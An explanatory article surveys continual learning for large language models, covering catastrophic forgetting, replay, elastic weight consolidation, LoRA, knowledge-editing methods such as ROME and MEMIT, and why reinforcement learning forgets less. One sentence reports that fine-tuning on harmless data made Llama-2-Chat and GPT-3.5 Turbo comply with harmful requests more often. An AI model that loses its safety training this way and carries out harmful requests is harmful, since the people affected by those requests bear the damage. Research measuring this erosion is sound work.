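# Continual learning for large language models: knowledge editing, fine-tuning and continual pretraining

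## What happens when a trained language model is trained again

Continual learning means trying to keep training a neural network on new facts, tasks or text without losing what it already knows. Developers of large language models, the text-predicting networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly don't do this. They train a model once, at great cost, and then freeze it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that telling a released model it did a good job has no effect on the model itself. Changing what the model has learned requires training it again, which tends to damage what it learned before.

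### Weights, loss and the knowledge cutoff

The weights of a model are the numbers inside it that training adjusts and that determine its output. A large model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the output is on some examples. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and the steps overshoot if it is too large. Each step is calculated only from the examples in the current batch, without regard to what the model learned earlier.

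Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model goes through a huge body of text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. For a text of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log P(token t | all earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. This training produces a model that continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and training raises the probability of those that score well.

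A model's pretraining text ends at some date, called its knowledge cutoff, and its weights contain nothing about later events. For example, a commenter on the online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* expected Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a cutoff of May 2025, to know some older essays on the commenter's website but not the site's newer documentation.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious way to move the cutoff forward is to resume training on newer text. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities or knowledge caused by training on something new. Neural network researchers had long expected some interference. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed that it would be mild, because the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 were the first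 to show that it was not mild, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024).

McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of the new ones, to 1% after five more rounds, and to zero by round 15. People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but gradually, and McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of that contrast.

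A model with only two weights can show how training on a new example damages what the model learned before. Its output is y = w1·x1 + w2·x2. It has learned one example, x = (1, 1) with correct answer y = 2, and has arrived at w = (1, 1). It is then trained only on a new example, x = (1, 0) with correct answer y = 3. The model's answer is 1, so the squared error is 4. Since the second input is zero, w2 doesn't affect the error, so its gradient is zero and only w1 changes. With a learning rate of 0.1, w1 goes from 1 to 1.4, then to 1.72, and so on towards 3, until training ends at w = (3, 1). The model now answers the new example correctly, but its answer to the old one has changed from 2, which was correct, to 4.

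The weights (3, −1) would have fit both the old and the new example. Training ends at (3, 1) instead because every pair with w1 = 3 fits the new example perfectly, and (3, 1) is the closest such pair to the starting point. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this as a general rule for linear models with more weights than the data can determine: gradient descent on the squared error ends at the nearest weights that fit the current task, whether or not they fit earlier tasks.

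Adding the old example back to the training data changes the loss to (w1 + w2 − 2)² + (w1 − 3)², whose only minimum is (3, −1). As w1 rises, the old answer rises above 2, and correcting that error pushes w2 down. Alternating between the two examples also works, but more slowly. After successive rounds of training on the new example, the old answer is 4, then 3, then 2.5, approaching 2. Evron and colleagues prove that in linear models this kind of cycling drives forgetting to zero, provided some setting of the weights fits every task.

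So the model forgets in this example because the old data is missing, not because it lacks capacity. (A third example, x = (0, 1) with y = 5, would exceed its capacity, since no pair of weights fits all three.) The same test works on real networks. Van de Ven and colleagues explain that a network that forgets task one while training on task two can learn both if the examples are interleaved. How much a model forgets also depends on how the tasks relate. Training on x = (1, −1) would have left the old answer unchanged, because the changes to w1 and w2 would cancel out in that answer. Evron and colleagues found that, after a single pass, forgetting is worst when tasks partly overlap, rather than when they are nearly identical or unrelated.

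### The standard remedies

Replay mixes old training data into the new data so that the model keeps training on what it learned before. It is the most direct remedy for forgetting, but it requires access to the old data. A hospital that adapts a commercial model, for example, usually cannot get the developer's pretraining text and has to use public or machine-generated substitutes.

A different approach keeps no old data and instead penalises changes to the weights that mattered for old tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, called their version elastic weight consolidation. Training minimises

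L(new task) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts overall. They compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the important weights. In their test on ten Atari games, scored so that human-level play on all ten would give 10, ordinary sequential training never got the total above 1, while the penalised network did learn to play several games.

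The two-weight model shows where this can fail. Both weights matter equally to the old example, so both get the same spring. If the springs pull as hard as the new loss, training stops at (2, 1), where the model answers 3 instead of 2 on the old example and 2 instead of 3 on the new one. The old answer depends on the sum w1 + w2, which springs on single weights cannot represent. A penalty that recorded how weights work together could, but it would need an entry for every pair of weights, so practitioners generally keep only one entry per weight. The result at (2, 1) is also a small example of the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which protecting a model against forgetting often reduces its ability to learn.

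Another approach is to freeze the old weights and add new modules. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) describes a system that freezes the existing network and adds a new one, called a column, for each task. Each new column is connected to the old ones so that it can use the features they learned. Because the old weights never change, training on a new task cannot degrade the old columns. However, the system grows with every task, and it needs a way to choose which column to use for a given input. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) applies a similar idea to language models but adds fewer parameters, because it trains only a small correction on top of the frozen weights.

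### Leaving the weights alone

Much of what looks to users like a model learning involves no training. In retrieval, software looks up documents and places them in the prompt, as when a chatbot searches the web. Memory features work similarly. According to Transformer, what Claude appears to remember about a user is text in a separate database that the model can consult.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes to take this much further. After each task, the model would write short notes that stay in every future prompt, plus longer documentation on disk to read when needed. The essay gives an example with invented numbers, in which the prompt limit is one million tokens and half is reserved for the current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days, by which time a new model might be available to compress them. The author acknowledges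 that models of the time were not very good at writing or using such notes. One of them, Kimi K2.5, kept mentioning a stored note where it was irrelevant.

### Measuring what a model has lost

The basic way to measure forgetting is to test the model on old tasks, train it on something new, and test it again. For a sequence of tasks, the usual forgetting score is each old task's best earlier result minus its final result, averaged over the old tasks. A related measure, backward transfer, is the final result on a task minus the result right after training on it. Suppose a model scores 80 on a task just after learning it, 90 after the next task and 70 at the end. Its forgetting on that task is 20 points and its backward transfer is −10.

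A pretrained model has no clear list of old tasks, so researchers test for forgetting with general benchmarks such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Losses in areas these benchmarks don't cover go unnoticed. A drop in score can also overstate the damage. French describes experiments in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, so the knowledge had not entirely gone, although later work found cases where it had.

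Sometimes a model's old answer should change. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Lionel Messi plays for Barcelona", which was true until 2021 and is now false. A model that still gives the old answer scores well on a retention test but is wrong. Replaying old text trains the model on outdated facts too. Studies of updating therefore need separate scores for facts that should stay, facts that should change and facts that are new.

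### How the surveys divide the field

Two surveys from 2024 organise the research on continual learning for language models differently. *Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Luo et al., 2024) sorts it by training stage: continual pretraining, continual instruction tuning, and continual alignment, which updates a model's values and preferences. Sorting by stage draws attention to how training at one stage can damage what a model learned at another. For example, a developer who resumes pretraining on a finished assistant may get a model that has more recent knowledge but follows instructions less well. The survey also compares continual learning with retrieval and with knowledge editing, which computes a targeted change to a few weight matrices (ROME and MEMIT are the best-known methods). It treats retrieval as a way to supply facts and domain knowledge, and leaves new tasks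 and tool use to training. That division now looks too strict, because developers routinely give coding agents written instructions and documentation to work from.

Shi and colleagues instead distinguish two kinds of change in a model. Vertical continuity runs from the general to the specific, as when a hospital adapts a general model to medicine, and the model may lose general knowledge. Horizontal continuity runs across time and subject areas, as when a social media company repeatedly updates a model to keep up with trends, and the model may lose what it learned in earlier rounds. The distinction is useful because it reflects who holds the old data. The hospital usually lacks it, but a large developer can store all of it, which removes the memory limit that much of the classical research assumed. Apart from one study of 159 domains, no study of continual pretraining listed in the survey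 went beyond eight successive stages, whereas a deployed model might need updates for years.

The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) keeps the division by stage, though its introduction mixes up the two earlier surveys' schemes. It adds three terms for how old and new knowledge interact. Collision means that new updates overwrite something the old knowledge needed, isolation means that the two are kept apart, and fusion means that they are combined. The new terms are only a modest gain because they correspond closely to the older remedies, in which penalties reduce collisions, modules isolate new knowledge from old, and replay fuses the two.

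A comparison of seven methods on the same model, T5-Large, under the same conditions is more useful. No method had both the best final scores and the least forgetting. The simplest baseline, which trained on one task after another with no protection against forgetting, had an average final score on one benchmark of 34 with the tasks in one order and 56 in another. A single before-and-after figure is therefore weak evidence unless the experimenters also varied the order. Chen and colleagues also separate two problems in continual alignment that earlier work tended to treat as one. Better memory helps when a model loses a behaviour it used to have, but not when two current norms contradict each other.

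### Continual learning and AI timelines

Released models do not learn on the job as people do, and this technical problem has become part of the debate over when AI will match humans at most work. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already called it a "key barrier" to artificial general intelligence in 2016. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, as Transformer reports. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and the researcher Nathan Lambert expected continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long prompts and written memory will be enough for most practical work, but acknowledges that notes pass on only information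 and that gains in general ability would have to wait for the next model. Much of the disagreement is about how much of what people learn on a job could be written down.

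## Editing single facts in the weights

Knowledge editing, the smallest kind of update to a model's weights, aims to replace a single fact, such as the location of a building, and leave everything else unchanged. If this worked reliably, a developer could correct a model within seconds, without the old training data or catastrophic forgetting. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (rank-one model editing).

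### Tracing where a model recalls a fact

In each layer of a GPT-style model, an attention block copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the token's hidden state, a vector carried from layer to layer.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter for a fact. The method runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls. In the third, they keep the noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. The more this restores the probability of "Seattle", the more that state matters.

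On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, feed-forward outputs had a larger effect (6.6 points) than attention outputs (1.6 points). Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the end of its name, and that later attention blocks carry the result to the end of the sentence.

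### The rank-one update

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices, and ROME changes the second one, W, in a single layer. The input to W is a vector k, the key, and the output is Wk, the value. On this view, W works as a memory in which the key represents the subject and the value holds the information stored about it.

To write "The Space Needle is in Paris" into the model, ROME first computes k*, the key for the Space Needle, as the average input to W at the last token of the name after various random prefixes. It then uses gradient descent to find v*, an output of W that would make the model answer "Paris". This step adjusts only a vector, not the weights. A penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, keeps completions of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. ROME then changes the matrix:

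W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W' is the edited matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The matrix C records which directions ordinary keys use and is estimated by averaging kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse. Λ is the gap between the wanted value and the current one, v* − Wk*, scaled so that W'k* equals v*. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, which measures how much k overlaps with k*. Of all the matrices that return v* for k*, W' has the smallest squared error on the existing memories.

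A memory with two dimensions shows what can go wrong. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so

W' = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[−1, 0], [1, 0]] = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1), at a right angle to k*, still returns (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with k*, returns (0, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). If that key belongs to another tower, the edit has also changed the information retrieved about that tower.

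C gives some protection. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is so common in the Wikipedia sample that it dominates C. The change to W is then close to [[−1, 0.75], [1, −0.75]], which preserves the output for (0.6, 0.8). The edited matrix still returns (0, 1) for k*, but it now returns (0.75, 0.25) for the rarer key (0, 1). In two dimensions, fixing the outputs for k* and one protected key determines the whole matrix, leaving no freedom to protect other keys. Real matrices have thousands of dimensions, but they also store a great many facts.

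Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. They edited GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, separately for each of 2,000 test records. After the edit, the new, false answer was more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before editing and 10.3% after plain fine-tuning on the same statement. In one example, Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL. The edited model credited Curie with the first vaccine, but its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same.

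### Many facts at once

ROME's formula handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. As Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli explain in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only asks for a small squared error, which makes it possible to solve for a whole batch in one step:

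Δ = R K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W, the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and R holds the gap for each fact. C₀ is ROME's C multiplied by a number that sets how much the old keys count. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT moves the output for the key (1, 0) only halfway to its target, to (0.5, 0.5). The overlapping key (0.6, 0.8) returns (0.3, 1.1), so the damage there is also halved.

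MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues up to layer 8, which supplies the rest. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in one batch, the new answer was more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, while the score for similar subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied to the same number of facts one after another, scored only 50.2% on the new facts. On the larger GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights), MEMIT scored 97.2%.

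### Storage and editing are different questions

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing a fact in GPT-J barely helps predict whether an edit will succeed once the layer is known, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where the model keeps its facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and tried editing each at nine layers. Edits at the layers ROME and MEMIT normally use worked even though tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger traces were slightly harder to edit.

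ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for rephrased prompts, for MEMIT and for fine-tuning. An edit can apparently override a fact from somewhere other than where the model normally recalls it. ROME's success is therefore weaker evidence about how models store knowledge, but this doesn't make ROME less useful for editing. Tracing did help with choosing which token to edit at, since ROME works better at the last token of the subject, which tracing had singled out, than at other tokens.

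### How the tests inflated success

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edited models can answer ordinary questions. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat's wrong answers. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under earlier test protocols. Rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, to 55.2% for MEMIT and 58.5% for ROME.

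When Yang and colleagues applied their stricter marking to ZsRE, an older benchmark, the average across methods and models fell from 95.6% to 43.8%, so harder questions were not the main cause of the low scores. One problem with the old marking was teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct earlier part of the answer at each step. For example, if the question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?" and the answer is "Horacio Coppola", a model that starts with the wrong name still receives "Horacio" as input and can then earn credit for "Coppola". In real use, the model has to continue from its own wrong token, which leads to more errors.

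The old protocols also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they ignored anything the model wrote after that. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model gave the expected "April 1st" but continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". For ROME and MEMIT, the cutoff affected scores more than teacher forcing alone. In a test on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions and normal task instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 93.0% to 85.1%. Letting the model decide where to stop lowered it from 78.3% to 55.6%, with another language model as the judge.

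### Successive edits

A deployed model would need repeated corrections. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited GPT-J with CounterFact statements one at a time. With ROME, new edits nearly always succeeded until some point between 100 and 1,000 edits. Then the model suddenly lost its earlier edits, new edits stopped working, and the model failed at simple language tasks. With MEMIT, the collapse came after about 1,400 edits in a run of 2,000. Even before the collapse, both methods gradually damaged earlier edits and facts about similar subjects. Single "disabling edits" caused ROME's collapses. These edits broke the model even when they were made first, and they moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did.

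*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced the disabling edits to a bug in the published code, which mixed two versions of the key in the update formula, one averaged over random prefixes and one from the bare prompt. The formula divides by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, which is always positive when both keys are the same but can come close to zero when they differ, making the update enormous. The repaired code made 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J without a sudden collapse. At the end, the model still rated the new fact as more likely than the old one in 97.9% of cases, against 62.4% with the original code. The edits still caused slower damage. For similar subjects, the true answer remained more likely than the newly inserted one in 59.5% of cases, against 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model.

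Yang and colleagues used the repaired version of ROME, and it still failed. After 1,000 successive QAEdit edits to each of Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, the methods averaged 9.3%. Most of that average came from FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, which reached 40.5% but badly damaged unrelated knowledge. ROME scored 0.1% on all three models, and MEMIT at most 0.2%. Strict marking doesn't fully explain the failure, because ROME scored only 3% to 11% under the old marking too. It is unclear why ROME still worked after 5,000 edits on GPT-J but not after 1,000 on these newer models.

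AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the update to the null space of the old keys, so it has no effect on any input made up of those keys. In the toy memory, protecting (0.6, 0.8) this way gives the same update as letting that key dominate C, and protecting a second, independent key would make any edit impossible. In a real model, the old keys use some directions heavily and others hardly at all. AlphaEdit treats the little-used directions as free to change, so the protection is approximate.

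Some of the best evidence that AlphaEdit is stable comes from *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which is critical of parameter-based editing in general. Ren, Song and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct successively with their full ZsRE dataset. With AlphaEdit, the model still gave the new answer to 69.5% of the edited questions and 55.5% of the rephrased ones, while with ROME both scores fell to nearly zero. On a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AlphaEdit left mathematical ability almost unchanged after 100 edits, whereas ROME nearly destroyed it. AlphaEdit did less well at preserving unrelated knowledge, and the reasoning model's score on this measure fell from 15.5 before editing to 8.0 after successive edits.

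Ren and colleagues also argue that such damage is inherent to weight editing. Hidden states vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the strongest direction is about 100 million times as strong as the weakest. If an edit shifts the hidden state by c along a direction where its usual size is s, the relative distortion is c/s. A shift of 0.01 is therefore negligible where s is 10 but ten times the usual size where s is 0.001. In the worst case, the shifts from different edits all point the same way, so the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits.

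However, a weak direction may not matter to the model's output, and Ren and colleagues describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis. Larger distortions correlated with lower success on the edited facts for ROME (rank correlation −0.86) and MEMIT (−0.96), but for AlphaEdit they found no significant relation with any of their four measures. The theory therefore fits ROME and MEMIT, which collapse, better than AlphaEdit, which doesn't, and it does not rule out stable editing.

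### Negations and implied facts

An edited model can give the new answer without having learned the new fact. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changed the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then tested the edited models on negated prompts, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On CounterFact, Llama edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of the normal prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. Editing with a negated statement instead ("is not English") made the model give the ruled-out answer ("English") to 83.0% of the normal prompts.

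Part of this may be a weakness of the models rather than the editing methods, since small language models often handle negation badly. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts, an exception to Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. In their other test, which avoids negation, the model judges whether the new statement is true or false. Qwen edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly, worse than guessing.

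Edits also have consequences for other facts. If an edit changes who a country's president is, the answer to a question about the president's birthplace should usually change too. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT have little effect even on the same fact in reverse. ROME's update responds to the key for the Space Needle, and a question that mentions only Paris produces a different key. Ren and colleagues tested implied facts, including reversed relations and alternative names. After successive edits with AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 8.6% on these. The reasoning model scored 7.6%, against 4.4% before any edit, and its reasoning often returned to the outdated fact. With a retrieval method called SCR, it scored 45.3%.

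### Editing against retrieval and fine-tuning

The largest comparison uses real changes to Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) turned changes from February to July 2024 into WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of 506,035 questions in eight successive rounds. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. On Llama-2-7b, MEMIT and both the original and repaired versions of ROME collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, an editor designed for long sequences, avoided collapse, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy was back to that of the unedited model.

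Retrieval did far better than any editor and at most doubled the time needed to answer. Its advantage is somewhat inflated because the retrieval memory contained the exact questions and answers used in the main test, but it still reached 78.6% on rephrased questions. It barely helped with questions that combine two updated facts, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after. The search found both facts in only about 10% of cases, and even then the models struggled to combine them. One advantage of ROME and MEMIT over retrieval is that an edited model runs as fast as the original.

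Ordinary fine-tuning shares that advantage, and it also beat the editing methods. Thede and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on each round of new facts. This worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, but accuracy then fell to its original level or below. Blending each round's adapter weights with the previous ones prevented most of the decline. This version learned less at first, but it overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates and kept learning new facts through all eight rounds.

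## Forgetting during fine-tuning, and methods that reduce it

Fine-tuning is further training on a relatively small dataset for a particular task or behaviour, such as answering medical questions or operating a company's software. It usually changes far more of the model than a single edit does, so it can damage more unrelated abilities. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several models on one set of instructions after another and found widespread losses in domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Larger models lost more, perhaps because they started with stronger abilities, though all the models tested had fewer than 70 billion weights. General instruction tuning seemed to reduce the damage.

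Fine-tuning can erode safety training in the same way, even when the new data is harmless. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often.

### Training a small correction

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, whereas LoRA trains only its small correction, called an adapter. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

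W' = W + γAB

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The number r is the rank, typically between 8 and 64. B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. For a 4096×4096 matrix at rank 16, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W.

The rank r limits the correction AB to a sum of r terms, each of which measures the input along one direction and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output. ROME's update has the same form with r = 1, but ROME calculates it with a formula to store one fact, whereas gradient descent trains A and B on a whole dataset.

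Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, using Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that is weak by current standards. They measured learning with HumanEval (164 short Python problems) or GSM8K, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.263 on HumanEval and averaged 0.545 on the three forgetting tests. With LoRA at rank 256, the scores were 0.224 and 0.617. LoRA learned about as much from 20 billion tokens as full fine-tuning did from 4 billion.

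LoRA did better with instruction data, which consisted of 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. At rank 256, it scored 0.498 on HumanEval, compared with 0.497 for full fine-tuning, and forgot less. At the more common rank of 16, it scored only 0.358 after the same amount of training.

For maths, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off. After training on mathematical web pages, it peaked at 0.293 on GSM8K, compared with 0.203 for LoRA, and the two methods scored almost the same on the old tests (0.613 and 0.616). Biderman and colleagues point out that these pages consist largely of English sentences. The pages therefore resemble the original pretraining text more than code does, which may be why neither method forgot much.

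### Forgetting at equal accuracy

A model that changes less will forget less, so LoRA's advantage on code could simply be a result of learning less. A fair test compares models that have learned the new task equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six text-classification tasks. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy, but LoRA did less damage to the model's predictions on a sample of its pretraining text. Weaker learning therefore doesn't fully explain why LoRA forgets less, at least for a small model on easy tasks.

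LoRA's advantage depends on the settings, and at high learning rates it forgot more than full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trace this to "intruder dimensions". Any weight matrix is a sum of pieces, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusts the existing strong pieces, while LoRA often adds strong new ones, the intruder dimensions, that are unlike any in the original matrix.

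Models with more of these intruders forgot more (rank correlation 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B). Shrinking the intruders after training reversed some of the forgetting, which is better evidence that they contribute to it. In a Llama-2-7B model with a rank-256 adapter for maths, cutting the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse.

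Intruders also accumulate over successive tasks. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging the adapter into the weights after each one, LoRA lost performance on the earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks did worst. A similar build-up might explain why successive LoRA updates on WikiBigEdit worked for only about 100,000 facts. Developers can avoid this build-up by keeping a separate adapter for each task, but then they need a way to choose the right adapter for each request.

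Later experiments closed much of the gap in learning between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as quickly and as well as full fine-tuning, provided it was applied to all the weight matrices, especially those in the feed-forward blocks. Its best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. LoRA fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapter could store, and in some cases when the batches were large.

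LoRA's higher learning rate may be a problem, because Shuttleworth and colleagues found more intruder dimensions at high rates. A developer who tunes LoRA only for the new task could lose its advantage on old tasks.

In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains this with a rough calculation. About 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each produce 320,000 right-or-wrong verdicts, each carrying roughly one bit of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million weights, more than enough to store this. In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source, every token of the answer carries information.

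### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Reinforcement learning also tends to damage old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, training dozens of models on maths, science questions and tool use. As accuracy on the new task rose with reinforcement learning, scores on six general benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, and in maths even small gains came with a sharp drop in benchmark scores.

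Their explanation rests on the KL divergence between the old and new models. For one input with possible outputs y, it is

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ P_old(y) · log(P_old(y) / P_new(y))

They averaged this over inputs from the new task only, so measuring it requires no old data. It still predicted how much the model forgot on old tasks, whichever training method they used.

The clearest results came from a toy setting, in which a small network partly learned two tasks, labelling pictures of clothing and telling even digits from odd ones, and then trained on the digits alone. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved did much worse. Even one that scales each change by its importance to the old task, as elastic weight consolidation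 does, explained only 58% in the toy setting.

Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on its own outputs. Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, where A and B are both correct. If it trains only on its own correct answers, it ends up giving A 80% of the time and B 20%, the same 4:1 ratio as before. If it trains on an answer key that always gives B, it ends up giving B every time.

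Both models are now always right, but KL(new ‖ old) is 0.69 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The lowest possible value for a model that is always right is 0.69. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove more generally that filtering a model's own outputs for correctness gives the fully correct distribution closest to the original model's. Their proof uses KL(new ‖ old) rather than KL(old ‖ new), but both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy setting.

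Lai and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2025. Reinforcement learning also trains on wrong answers, by lowering their probability, and they argued that these negative examples protect old abilities. To test this, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained models on the science questions with four methods. An on-policy method that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well as standard reinforcement learning. A method that used wrong answers from another model behaved like supervised fine-tuning. These results are good evidence against the rival explanation, though they come from one task.

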